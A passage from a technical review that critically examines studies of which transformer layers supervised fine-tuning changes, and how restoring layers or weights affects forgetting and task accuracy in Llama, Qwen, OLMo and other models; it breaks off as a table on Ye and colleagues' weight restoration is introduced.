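If both checkpoints played the same hands, the samples are not independent, and the standard error depends on how many results changed. If the model lost 20 hands and gained none, the fall is 20/√20, or 4.5 standard errors. If it lost all 41 hands it had solved at the peak and gained 21 others, the fall is 20/√62, or 2.5 standard errors. Measuring from the highest-scoring checkpoint also exaggerates the fall a little. Checkpoints 100 to 150 average 37.5 solved hands, and a fall from there to 21 is about 2.3 standard errors.

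So the fall is probably real, but it is small enough to be hard to trace to particular layers. A hybrid that recovered half of the loss would solve about ten more hands than the fine-tuned model, or roughly 1.5 standard errors if we again treat the samples as independent. With several hybrids on each curve, a gain of that size could easily occur by chance. Qwen solved only six fewer OOD hands after fine-tuning, down from 46 to 40, so there was almost no loss for restoration to recover.

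The ID results are much more reliable. Llama's ID accuracy was below 40% at checkpoint 140 and nearly 80% at checkpoint 1,100, a difference of about 90 hands. The standard error of this difference is at most 4.6 percentage points.

### August: restoring towards the pre-trained model

Jin, Lv and colleagues restored the pre-trained model's singular vectors layer by layer, starting at the first layer and extending to later ones. They reported that in-distribution accuracy fell most when the restoration reached the middle layers, which were layers 10 to 20 in Llama and 10 to 15 in Qwen. Out-of-distribution accuracy was more sensitive to restoring layers 0 to 9 and layers from 20 onwards. They concluded that SFT puts task-specific knowledge mainly in the middle layers, while layers nearer the two ends maintain general abilities.

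They also claim that restoring the first 25% of layers recovers "70 to 80%" of a model's OOD performance. The restored Llama model would score between 15.0% and 15.8% (about 35 to 37 hands) if this is a share of the lost accuracy, but only 12.3% to 14.0% (about 29 to 33 hands) if it is a share of the peak score.

A similar figure elsewhere in the paper suggests the second reading. Jin, Lv and colleagues say that RL restored up to 85% of Llama's OOD performance, raising it from 8.97% to 15.38%. The 85% is closer to the new score's share of the peak (88%) than to the share of the loss recovered (75%). On the second reading, the claim is weak for Llama, because the fine-tuned model was already at 51% of its peak with no layers restored. The claim would make no sense for Qwen, because the fine-tuned model was at 87% of its peak, so 70% or 80% would be a decline.

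Restoring the middle layers to their pre-trained weights may have lowered ID accuracy by bringing back format errors rather than by removing card-game arithmetic. Counting the format errors for each hybrid would distinguish between these explanations.

The August paper reads like a draft. It still contains notes such as "TODO", gives the Qwen model's size as 7B in some places and 8B in others, and lists identifying which layers drive out-of-distribution improvements as future work.

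### September: restoring towards the best checkpoint

In the September paper, Jin and colleagues restored layers towards the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy, which avoids the problem with format errors. The setup sections of both papers list the query, key and value matrices, but the August paper also includes the input and output embeddings, while the September paper instead includes the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a layer's weights.

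They report that Llama's ID accuracy fell significantly when they restored its first 30 layers, and that its OOD accuracy recovered with "the restoration of first 10 and last 5 layers". They conclude from this that task-specific knowledge doesn't depend much on the last several layers, and that the first and last layers strongly affect OOD capabilities. Qwen's OOD accuracy stayed "relatively robust".

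| | August paper | September paper and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference checkpoint | Pre-trained model | Checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy |
| Layers whose restoration lowers ID accuracy, Llama | 10 to 20 | First 30 |
| Layers whose restoration lowers ID accuracy, Qwen | 10 to 15 | First 25 in version 1, first 15 later |
| Layers whose restoration raises OOD accuracy, Llama | 0 to 9, and 20 onwards | First 10 and last 5 |
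| Layers whose restoration raises OOD accuracy, Qwen | Both ends, as in Llama | Little effect |

The change in Qwen's ID figure matters because it affects how many layers can be ruled out as the source of the drop in accuracy. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers. If ID accuracy falls as the restoration covers the first 25, only the last three can be ruled out, but if it has fallen by layer 15, nearly half of the model can be.

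The claim about both ends of Llama appears in both papers, but the late end narrowed from all layers after layer 20 to the last five. For Qwen, the claim that task knowledge sits in the middle layers was replaced by a weaker one, that this knowledge doesn't depend much on the last layers. The September layer analysis also gives no percentage for the recovery.

Both papers probably analyse the same Llama training run, since they report the same peak of 17.52% and treat checkpoint 1,100 as the end of SFT. Their agreement about Llama therefore isn't an independent replication. A second run with a different random seed would be a better test.

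The claim that SFT causes damage by rotating singular vectors has held up better than the claims about layers. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Jin, Ni and colleagues, builds on it with a training method that penalises drift in the strongest singular directions of the pre-trained weights.

### The Llama model's 40 layers

Where the "last 5 layers" sit depends on how many layers the model has. Meta's configuration file for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision lists 40 in the language part. Of these, 32 come from the text-only Llama 3.1 8B, and the other eight are cross-attention layers, which bring in information from images. Counting from 0, the cross-attention layers are 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38.

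The card game uses only text, and Hugging Face's standard code for the model skips the cross-attention layers when the input has no image. Only 32 layers would then run, and fine-tuning would leave the other eight unchanged. If Jin and colleagues used this code, restoring some of the layers had no effect.

This hardly distorts their results. They restored layers in steps of five, and each group of five contains exactly one cross-attention layer, so every step restored four working layers. The fraction restored is therefore the same whether we count all 40 layers or only the 32 that run. The first ten layers contain the first eight of the 32, or a quarter, the first 30 contain 24, or three quarters, and the last five contain the last four, or an eighth.

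### What the sweep can show about each end

The result for Llama's first ten layers is easier to interpret. At that point in the sweep, those ten layers had their earlier weights and the other 30 were still fine-tuned, so this was an ordinary block restoration. A mismatch between restored and fine-tuned layers would usually lower accuracy, but OOD accuracy rose. If the rise is not due to chance, fine-tuning changed the first ten layers in a way that hurt performance under the new rule. Recovering three quarters of the loss would be 15 hands, or about 2.1 standard errors.

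Jin and colleagues returned the last five layers to their earlier state only after restoring the first 35. The gain at that stage could therefore come from removing a mismatch between the two groups of layers.

Jin and colleagues say that restoring the singular vectors "nearly rolls back the performance", so the September curve also had to end near the accuracy of checkpoint 140. Its late rise may therefore only make up for an earlier dip.

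The August sweep has less of this problem. Its reference was the pre-trained model, which probably scored close to zero on this test, since the Llama model solved no hands at checkpoint 10. Restoring every layer would not be expected to produce a high score, so a recovery in the late layers would be stronger evidence there. But the August paper places the recovery anywhere from layer 20 onwards, and the sweep still tested the late layers only after restoring the early ones. The missing experiment would restore only layers 35 to 39, leave the first 35 fine-tuned, and test whether OOD accuracy rises.

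The ID result may understate how much task knowledge the last layers hold. Jin and colleagues infer that they hold little, since ID accuracy fell as the first 30 layers were restored and changed less after that. But most of the gain from fine-tuning may already have been lost by layer 30. Restoring the last ten layers could then cause no further loss, even if the complete fine-tuned model needed them.

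For example, suppose ID accuracy is 75% after fine-tuning and 35% at the reference checkpoint, and that the new skill needs changes in both an early layer and layer 36. Restoring the early layer lowers accuracy to 35%. Restoring layer 36 later in the sweep then changes nothing, even though restoring it alone would also lower accuracy to 35%. Restoring only the last ten layers would test the conclusion directly. If ID accuracy stayed near its fine-tuned level, the skill wouldn't need the changes in those layers.

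### Restoration after reinforcement learning

After SFT, both teams trained the models further with RL, which rewarded any correct formula, even if it wasn't the one in the training data. Jin, Lv and colleagues report that Llama's OOD accuracy rose from 8.97% to 15.38% (21 to 36 hands) and Qwen's from 17.09% to 19.66% (40 to 46 hands). Neither model clearly beat its earlier SFT peak.

In the September paper's denser sweep, RL recovered OOD accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the mix of rewards, because the algorithm has little to learn from when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed.

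Jin and colleagues then ran the layer experiment on the RL models, this time restoring singular vectors to their values at the end of SFT. In Llama, both ID and OOD accuracy fell as they restored more layers, though OOD accuracy moved somewhat irregularly around layers 15 to 25. Qwen's accuracy changed less but had similar irregularities in the same range. They conclude that RL affects all of Llama's layers fairly uniformly.

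Jin, Lv and colleagues had done a similar test in August by replacing the RL models' singular vectors with those from SFT. Llama's out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, while Qwen's fell only from 19.8% to 19.0%.

The fall in OOD accuracy is expected, because full restoration returns the model to a state with lower OOD accuracy. The fall in ID accuracy is odd, because RL had lowered ID accuracy and restoring all the SFT weights should eventually raise it. If it fell throughout, the likely cause is damage from combining parts of two checkpoints. Such damage could also have affected the SFT sweep.

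The RL result points to changes throughout the stack, whereas we might expect RL to repair mainly the two ends of Llama if that was where SFT had done most of the harm to general ability. Another test in the September paper also suggests that RL doesn't simply undo what SFT did. Jin and colleagues gave the models 300 ID and 300 OOD prompts and compared their internal activations along the two directions in which these varied most. After RL, the activations were further from those of the best SFT checkpoint than they had been at the end of SFT. The model had still regained much of its OOD accuracy, so a model can recover an ability without its layers returning to their earlier weights.

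Jin and colleagues measured how far singular vectors had rotated in one matrix of the first layer and found overlapping curves for SFT and RL, although the two kinds of training had opposite effects on OOD accuracy. They say they can't explain the difference and leave the mechanism as an open question. In the revised paper, they also call the controlled tasks "diagnostic environments" that don't fully represent open-ended reasoning.

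### How much ordinary post-training forgets

Training a model on 100,000 examples of a single card game is unusual, so the amount of forgetting may be unusual too. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on Open-R1, a dataset of worked mathematical and reasoning problems. Average OOD accuracy over six benchmarks, including tests of science questions, instruction following and truthfulness, fell from 55.26 to 51.11 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 46.36 to 41.98 for the 3-billion-parameter one. RL then raised the scores to 54.64 and 43.57. Qwen models can therefore lose general ability during SFT, even though they lost little in the card-game experiment.

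The drop varied widely between the benchmarks in this average. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by 9.2 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and by 7.5 on TruthfulQA, but by only 1.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In these runs, the starting model had the best OOD score. In the card game, by contrast, OOD accuracy first rose during SFT and then fell.

Llama also got worse at other tasks while training on the card game. Between the best OOD checkpoint and the end of SFT, its scores fell from 44% to 32% on GPQA and from 46% to 36% on MMLU-Pro. RL brought GPQA back to 44% but MMLU-Pro only to 37%. The layer sweep measured only card-game performance, and recovery there doesn't guarantee recovery on other tasks.

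Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, studied nearly 30 pairs of models before and after common kinds of post-training. They counted individual questions, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another has the same average score as before. Forgetting is the share of all N questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after:

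$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{question } i \text{ right before and wrong after}\}$$

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only lucky guesses that later turned unlucky. For questions with k options and accuracies a_pre and a_post, Harmon and colleagues subtract the amount expected from guessing:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1} \times (1 - a_{\text{post}})$$

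With four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula subtracts 2 percentage points. If no answers changed from wrong to right, forgetting is 10% before the correction and 8% after it. (The paper's own version of this example gives about 6%, which doesn't match the formula.)

Harmon and colleagues classify forgetting below 10% as low, from 10% to 20% as moderate, and above 20% as high. Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models on reasoning examples usually caused little forgetting and greatly improved mathematics and logic, but losses were moderate for knowledge and high for culture. Larger models tended to forget less after instruction tuning. The researchers conclude that common training pipelines cause far less forgetting than much earlier work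 on sequential training suggests.

At its peak, the Llama model had solved 41 of the 234 hands. It then lost between 20 and 41 of them, depending on how many new ones it gained. That is between about half and all of the hands it had solved, but only 8.5% to 17.5% of all 234, which this measure counts as low or moderate. Harmon and colleagues recommend reporting the maximum possible forgetting because a model can't lose more correct answers than it had.

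They found similar forgetting after SFT and RL on reasoning examples. But when Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared models that did about equally well on the new task in *RL's Razor*, RL preserved earlier abilities significantly better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities had moved from the base model's on the new task, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. RL tends to find solutions that stay close to the base model, whereas SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it. The divergence is measured for the whole model, without information about individual layers. In the card-game experiment, it would be useful to check whether restoring the first ten layers also brings the hybrid's answer probabilities closer to the base model's. If it does, the gain in OOD accuracy may come from a smaller overall change in behaviour, and restoring other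 layers until the probabilities moved back by the same amount might work just as well.

A model can answer wrongly after training and still have the knowledge, as Harmon and colleagues point out. They found that models with extra training on code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, which made the answer hard to extract. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem. The same method could show what happened to Llama in the card game. If a few solved hands with kings worth 13 brought OOD accuracy back to 17%, the model would still have the arithmetic and would only have stopped applying the rule.

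## Where weights change most, and what happens when those layers are swapped

The card-game experiments tested what happens when layers return to an earlier state. Measuring how much each layer changed is simpler, because it requires only the two checkpoints and some text to run through them. The last layers usually change most, but this alone doesn't show that fine-tuning stores new skills there, because a large change may have other causes.

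### Measuring change

The most direct measure is the size of the weight difference. In symbols, the measure that Zhao and colleagues apply to each layer ℓ is

$$\Delta W^{(\ell)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in \{W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O\}} \lVert W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F^2}$$

where the bars with a subscript F denote the Frobenius norm, the root of summed squares used earlier. This is an absolute size, so a change of 0.1 counts the same in a layer with large weights as in one with small weights. Dividing by the norm of the original weights gives a relative measure.

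Other measures compare the running vectors that the two models produce for the same text. For cosine similarity, Zhao and colleagues average each input's vectors over its tokens, take the cosine of the angle between the base model's average and the fine-tuned model's, and then average over N inputs:

$$\text{cos}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i \rVert\, \lVert y_i \rVert}$$

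Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the inputs relate to one another. The base model's N vectors form the rows of a matrix X, and the fine-tuned model's form the rows of Y. After subtracting the mean of each column, the experimenter computes

$$K_X = XX^{\top}, \qquad K_Y = YY^{\top}, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_X^2)\, \operatorname{tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

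K_X is a table of dot products between the vectors for each pair of inputs, so it shows which inputs lie close together in the base model. CKA is the cosine between the two tables and equals 1 if they are proportional.

Cosine similarity and CKA can disagree completely. Suppose four inputs have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the base model. If fine-tuning rotates them all by 90 degrees, the cosine between each input's old and new vectors is 0, but CKA is 1 because the inputs keep their relative positions. If fine-tuning instead triples the first coordinate of each vector, every cosine is 1, but CKA falls to 40/√(8 × 328), or 0.78.

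Both measures also include changes from earlier layers, since the vector after layer 20 contains whatever layers 1 to 20 added. Suppose fine-tuning changes what each layer adds by one unit, in unrelated directions. The distance between the original and fine-tuned models' vectors is then 1 after the first layer, 1.4 after the second and 2 after the fourth, even though every layer changed by the same amount. Whether the relative difference also grows depends on how fast the vectors grow. A low CKA at layer 40 therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning changed layer 40 in particular.

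### The profile in OLMo 2 and Mistral

Zhao and colleagues applied these measures to Mistral-7B and to OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They left out Llama and Qwen because the official instruction-following versions of those models also went through preference training after SFT, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers. Comparing those versions with their base models would mix the effects of SFT with those of preference training.

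In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, CKA between the base and SFT versions stays above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64, then falls to about 0.94 in the last layer. The distance between the two versions' average vectors stays below 1 for most of the depth and exceeds 12 in the last five layers. This is partly because the vectors in both versions become much larger over roughly the last fifth of the layers, so the same relative change produces a larger distance.

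To measure how weights change, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models themselves. In OLMo2-13B, the norm of the change in the attention matrices was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose from the midpoint onwards, and passed 0.10 in the last layer. Each of these four matrices has 5,120 × 5,120 entries, so a norm of 0.10 means that a typical entry moved by about 0.00001. Every layer changed slightly, and the last changed about twice as much as the first ones.

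They also report a correlation of −0.79 between weight change and cosine similarity across the layers of this model. This is weak evidence that the weight changes caused the vectors to diverge, because one quantity rises with depth and the other falls, and any two quantities that trend with depth will correlate across layers. The weight changes also come from the researchers' own training runs, whereas the comparison of vectors uses the official checkpoints.

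Another test applied the output matrix to each layer's vector to check whether it predicted the next token. In OLMo2-32B, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers, then climbed above 60% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, before falling to 52% at the last layer. Zhao and colleagues link this rise to task adaptation. However, the output matrix only works on vectors in the form it was trained on, and a base model must also convert its vectors to that form by the last layer. Attributing the rise to fine-tuning would require showing that it occurs at a different depth, or reaches a different accuracy, in the base model.

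From these measurements, Zhao and colleagues conclude that new information overwrites old features in the last layers, which they call "the primary locus of catastrophic forgetting", and that the middle layers combine new and old knowledge. None of the measurements so far tests what the model forgot, so they can't show where forgetting happens.

### Do the last layers change because of how they are trained?

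Zhao and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause for the profile. The training signal starts at the output and may weaken as it travels back, in which case the early layers would change less regardless of what they contain.

Two things complicate this explanation. The residual stream gives the training signal a direct path to every layer, because each layer only adds to the running vector. Common optimisers such as Adam also divide each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so a layer whose gradients are uniformly ten times smaller still moves about as far. How far a layer moves then depends more on whether its gradient keeps pointing the same way from batch to batch, since a layer whose updates cancel out ends up close to where it started.

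As part of a study of 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, forced every layer to change by the same amount. Billa ran 290 test inputs through each model before and after training and compared the vectors at seven depths. The main measure was Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It runs from 0 to about 1.41. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances, whose slope is positive if change increases towards the output.

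Under ordinary training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs. Part of the slope came from Billa's default setting, which lowered the learning rate by 5% for each layer further from the output, so the first layer of a 12-layer model had only 57% of the last layer's rate. But the slopes were still positive when all layers had the same rate, so the setting can't fully explain them.

In the equalised runs, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step so that

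$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert}{\lVert W_\ell \rVert} = 0.001$$

for every layer. The direction of each update stayed the same. If the last layers' vectors had changed more only because those layers took larger steps, the slope should have disappeared.

The results below are for training on next-token prediction, the objective closest to SFT. Llama and Qwen are sequential models, meaning the feed-forward step takes as input the vector after attention has added to it. In a parallel model, both steps take the same vector as input.

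| Model | Design | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equalised steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Among the four small models, the slope grew in the sequential ones and shrank or vanished in the parallel ones. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, the pattern was reversed. Billa concludes that late layers tend to change more for several reasons, and that the mix of reasons depends on the model's design, training objective and size. Of the six models, the larger OPT model is the most similar to an ordinary Llama or Qwen model, because it is sequential and has more than a billion parameters. Equalising the steps removed more than half of its slope.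 However, this result comes from one run of one model, and none of Billa's runs used instruction data.

The slope can also be near zero when some layers change much more than others. In the equalised Pythia-160m run, the distance was 0.37 near the input, 0.96 at 40% of the depth and 0.48 at the output. The middle of the model changed most, and a straight line fitted to such a rise and fall is nearly flat.

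The equalised runs have two limitations. Billa chose the step size to give about as much total change as ordinary training, but the tables show far more change in some models. At 40% of the depth in Pythia-160m, the distance was 0.09 after ordinary training and 0.96 after equalised training, so the runs differ in how much the model changed as well as where. Equalising also amplifies noise, because a layer with almost no useful gradient still has to take a full-sized step in a direction set by noise. Billa gives this as the likely reason the slope disappeared or turned negative in all four small decoder models under SimCSE, an objective that trains a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence.

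The remaining slopes are also weaker evidence of specialisation than they look, because differences between the vectors can accumulate from layer to layer. A slope could be positive even if every layer changed equally and none specialised. To isolate one layer's contribution, an experimenter could feed the same vector into the versions of that layer from before and after fine-tuning and compare what each adds.

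Billa also tested whether the layers that change most are the best ones to train. In BERT, an older model that learns to fill in missing words, LoRA on the layers that had changed most gave a loss of 2.440 on that task. LoRA on randomly chosen layers, with the same number of trainable parameters, gave a better loss of 2.305. In Mamba, which isn't a transformer, training the layers that had changed most worked better than training random ones in five of six comparisons.

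### Layers that stand out before fine-tuning

If the important layers depend more on the model than on the task, researchers should be able to find them before fine-tuning. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues tried this with four Llama models and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025).

They began with block restoration, restoring each group of five neighbouring layers in turn and measuring the loss on test examples of the new task. They call a layer critical if restoring the group centred on it raises the loss a lot.

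Liu and colleagues did this for each model with five datasets, including general instructions, school mathematics and yes-or-no questions. Each model's layers ranked similarly across datasets, with an average rank correlation between pairs of datasets that ranged from 0.61 for Phi-3-mini to 0.87 for Llama-2-13B-Chat. The rankings differed between models even on the same dataset.

The researchers then looked for a sign of these layers in the model before fine-tuning. For each layer, they averaged its CKA similarity with the two layers before it and the two after it:

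$$\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j \in \{-2,-1,1,2\}} \text{CKA}\big(X^{(\ell)}, X^{(\ell+j)}\big)$$

This analysis uses CKA between layers of one model, whereas Zhao and colleagues compare the same layer in two models. A low CKA value here means that the vectors change quickly around that depth. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they changed quickly between layers 8 and 14 and little after layer 15.

Layers with a low δ also mattered most after fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rank correlation between δ and the loss after restoration was between −0.84 and −0.88 on all five datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it ranged from −0.72 to −0.97.

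All five models had already been instruction-tuned, so the method predicts the effects of a second round of fine-tuning. For the Llama-2-7B base model, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. Liu and colleagues' finding may therefore not apply to the first round of SFT on a pre-trained model.

The correlations also rest on few independent data points. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and therefore 28 groups of five consecutive layers, but neighbouring groups share four layers, and at most six groups have no layers in common. Two smooth curves with so few independent points can correlate strongly by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because the pattern recurs across several models and datasets, and because groups of three and seven layers gave similar results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

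Critical layers may also simply be fragile. Where the vectors change quickly, any disturbance might raise the loss, whether or not it undoes something the model learned. Adding random changes of the same size to each group of layers would test this. If the loss rose in the same places, the method would be finding layers that are sensitive in general rather than layers that hold the new task.

Liu and colleagues examined what the vectors contain at one of these depths, layer 12 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, by removing the direction in which the vectors vary most and letting the model continue. On a set of science questions, 87% of the answers kept their meaning, while the wording of the introductory template changed in 62%, which suggests that this direction mainly affects format. The loss in the restoration test includes every token of the target answer, even stock openings and layout, so part of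 the rise in loss may come from losing a style of answering.

### Swapping blocks between base and SFT models

Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test, in which they divided their models into blocks of layers and swapped each block between the base and SFT versions. In the results they describe for OLMo2-13B with the base model's output head, swapping the first 20% of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001, swapping the last 20% lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. They take this as a sign that the middle layers hold general knowledge and absorb new knowledge without overwriting it, while the last layers depend closely on their neighbours.

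These differences are too small to support that conclusion. The full MMLU test has 14,042 questions, so the three differences correspond to about 14, 28 and 42 questions. At 65% accuracy, the standard error of a single score is about 0.004, which is larger than any of the differences. On a sample of 1,000 questions, which Zhao and colleagues use for some of their other measurements, the standard error would be 0.015 and the differences would be one, two and three questions.

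Comparing the two models question by question, as with the card-game hands, may not be precise enough either. If the swap changes more than 441 results, about 3% of the test, a net gain of 42 questions is less than two standard errors. Replacing eight of the model's 40 layers could easily change that many.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is small but point out that the trend is similar across datasets and models. Many small differences in the same direction can be good evidence if they are independent, but these are only partly independent because the researchers tested each hybrid on several datasets. A hybrid that happens to work well may do slightly better on all of them. Zhao and colleagues also write that middle swaps "can occasionally lead to slight improvements", which is a weaker claim than saying they regularly do.

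Even if the measurement were precise, there could be at least two reasons why swapping the middle layers does no harm. SFT may have put useful knowledge there that works well with the base model's other layers, or it may have changed nothing there that MMLU measures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effects are small because the base and SFT models differ so little. A swap can locate a difference between two models only if there is one, so a benchmark on which their scores are far apart would be a better test. The researchers' experiments with training only some of the layers, which a later section covers, produced much larger differences.

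### Restoring eight-layer blocks in a Llama model

The gap between the base and instruct models is much larger on the revision task that Jiang and colleagues used, where the text must reach an exact number of words and contain required words. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct succeeded on 79% of these tasks within eight revisions. The base model succeeded on 0.6% in a comparison that used a plain-text prompt format.

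The researchers restored base weights to the instruct model in four blocks of eight layers: 0–7, 8–15, 16–23 and 24–31. A fifth unit, the "output package", consists of the final normalisation and the output matrix. They screened these units, along with the sham and the scattered set of layers described earlier, on 96 single revisions and 120 complete tasks. The single revisions used 24 texts, each with four target lengths that made it 2 or 10 words too long or too short.

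The screening singled out layers 8–15 and the output package. Jiang and colleagues tested both at half and full strength against the sham, then confirmed the drop in success on the separate set of 360 tasks. Llama therefore needs its instruction-tuned weights in these places to do the task well. Jiang and colleagues haven't shown that the effect belongs only to this run of neighbouring layers ("unique contiguity remains unresolved"), and another set of layers of the same size might matter as much.

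The opposite test put instruct weights into the base model and measured how often its edits added words to text that was too short or removed words from text that was too long.

| Instruct weights in the base model | Edits in the right direction, of 96 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 (25%) |
| Layers 8–15 | 57 (59%) |
| Output package | 45 (47%) |
| Both | 78 (81%) |

The layers add 33 correct edits and the output package adds 21. Together they add 54, the sum of their separate gains, so by this measure neither contribution depends on the other.

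But the right direction isn't enough to complete the task. With both units in place, the base model succeeded on only 10 of 120 complete tasks. Jiang and colleagues also scored the size of each edit. If c is the requested change in the number of words and a is the actual change, the score is

$$-\min\left(\left|\frac{a}{c} - 1\right|,\ 10\right)$$

so a perfect edit scores 0 and an edit that leaves the length unchanged scores −1. The base model with both units scored 0.27 lower on average than the base model alone. It also scored 2.2 lower than a base model that had received the output package and a scattered set of instruct layers. On this measure, layers 8–15 did worse than layers from elsewhere in the model. The changes in layers 8–15 and the output package are necessary for the skill, but they aren't sufficient.

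A probe on the base model's final vector correctly classified texts as too long or too short in 90% of cases, compared with 88% for the instruct model. The base model therefore already had this information, but it rarely used it. The instruct weights seem to add information about the size of the correction. The probe distinguished a 2-word error from a 10-word error 85% of the time with the instruct model's vector, compared with 63% with the base model's.

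It isn't clear how much of this skill comes from SFT, since Meta's instruct model also had preference training. Jiang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers trained with SFT alone. In the same plain-text format, it succeeded on 4.4% of the tasks, compared with 47.7% for Meta's instruct model. Most of the gap may come from either the later training stages or Meta's data, so layers 8–15 could be important for reasons that have little to do with SFT.

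Similar layers stand out in two other Llama experiments. Llama-2-7B-Chat's vectors change fastest between layers 8 and 14. In the August card-game paper, in-distribution accuracy fell most as restoration reached layers 10 to 20 of the 40-layer vision model, or layers 8 to 16 not counting the cross-attention layers. The three experiments use different tasks and measures, and each has weaknesses, but they all point to the second quarter of the stack rather than the last layers, where weights and vectors usually change most. However, Jiang and colleagues' result also implicates the output matrix.

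The location differs in other model families. Jiang and colleagues repeated the restoration with Qwen3 8B (36 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), and the screening identified different parts of each model. They compared full restoration with the sham on 480 tasks.

| Model | Layers restored | Change in success, percentage points | Change in final length error, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0–8 | −6.5 | +77.9 |
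| Qwen3 8B | 9–17 | −5.2 | +15.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21–30 | −29.8 | +80.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31–41 | −22.9 | +118.8 |

Restoring the first nine layers of Qwen3 8B increased its length error about as much as restoring layers 21–30 did in Gemma. Qwen's success rate fell much less than Gemma's, but Qwen had succeeded on only 9.6% of these tasks to begin with, so its rate had little room to fall. Length error had no such limit.

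## Restoring individual parameters and matrix types instead of whole layers

One layer of Llama-3-8B has about 218 million weights in seven matrices. Restoring the layer returns all of them to their earlier values, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. An experimenter could instead change individual weights, or one type of matrix in every layer. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, restored individual weights in Llama models they had trained to answer factual questions. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, altered the attention or feed-forward matrices in every layer of several Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models.

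### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Ye and colleagues had the model answer questions from memory on 24 topics from Wikipedia. The training examples and the in-distribution (ID) test came from ten topics about locations. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used the other 14 topics, such as who wrote a book or founded a company.

Before any training, the researchers measured how well the pre-trained model knew each fact. They turned each fact into 21 unfinished sentences, such as "Painblanc is located in", and sampled ten completions of each. They assigned facts that the model never completed correctly to level 0 and divided the rest into four equal ranges by the share of correct completions, from at most 25% at level 1 to more than 75% at level 4. For Llama-3-8B, about a quarter of the 75,944 training facts were at level 0 and a tenth at level 4.

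They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for one epoch on facts from each level. Their main score is the unweighted average of accuracy on the five levels of test facts.

In the Llama-3 models, accuracy peaked at 240 examples. When Llama-3-8B was trained on level 0 facts, its ID accuracy was 8.86 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. The "up to 14%" in the paper's abstract is the 13.69-point difference between training on 1,920 examples from level 0 and 240 examples from level 2, so it reflects a change in both the number of examples and their level.

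Extra data does harm mainly when the model doesn't know the facts it is trained on (level 0) or barely knows them (level 1). In the models that Ye and colleagues later restored, going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered ID accuracy from 55.3% to 45.0% for level 0 and from 58.0% to 52.4% for level 1. For level 2 it fell by only half a point, and for level 4 it rose from 54.0% to 55.2%.

Such training also taught the model few of those facts. After 1,920 examples from level 0, it answered only 16.6% of its own training questions and 1.75% of the level 0 test questions. It also did much worse on facts it had partly known, scoring 16.1% on level 1 test facts, compared with 36.6% for a model trained on level 2.

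Ye and colleagues link the decline to how far the fine-tuned model's predictions move from the pre-trained model's. For facts from level 4, they took the fine-tuned model's ten most likely first tokens of the answer and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to them. The divergence shrank as the training set grew to about 240 examples, then increased, most of all for levels 0 and 1. This is a correlation, so they then undid some of the weight changes.

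### Restoring the weights that changed most

For a weight with value p before fine-tuning and s after it, Ye and colleagues compute the relative change

$$r = \frac{|s - p|}{|p|}$$

They rank all the model's weights by r and restore those with the largest r to their pre-trained state, starting with the top 1%. The table below gives the change in ID accuracy, in percentage points, for Llama-3-8B after 1,920 examples.

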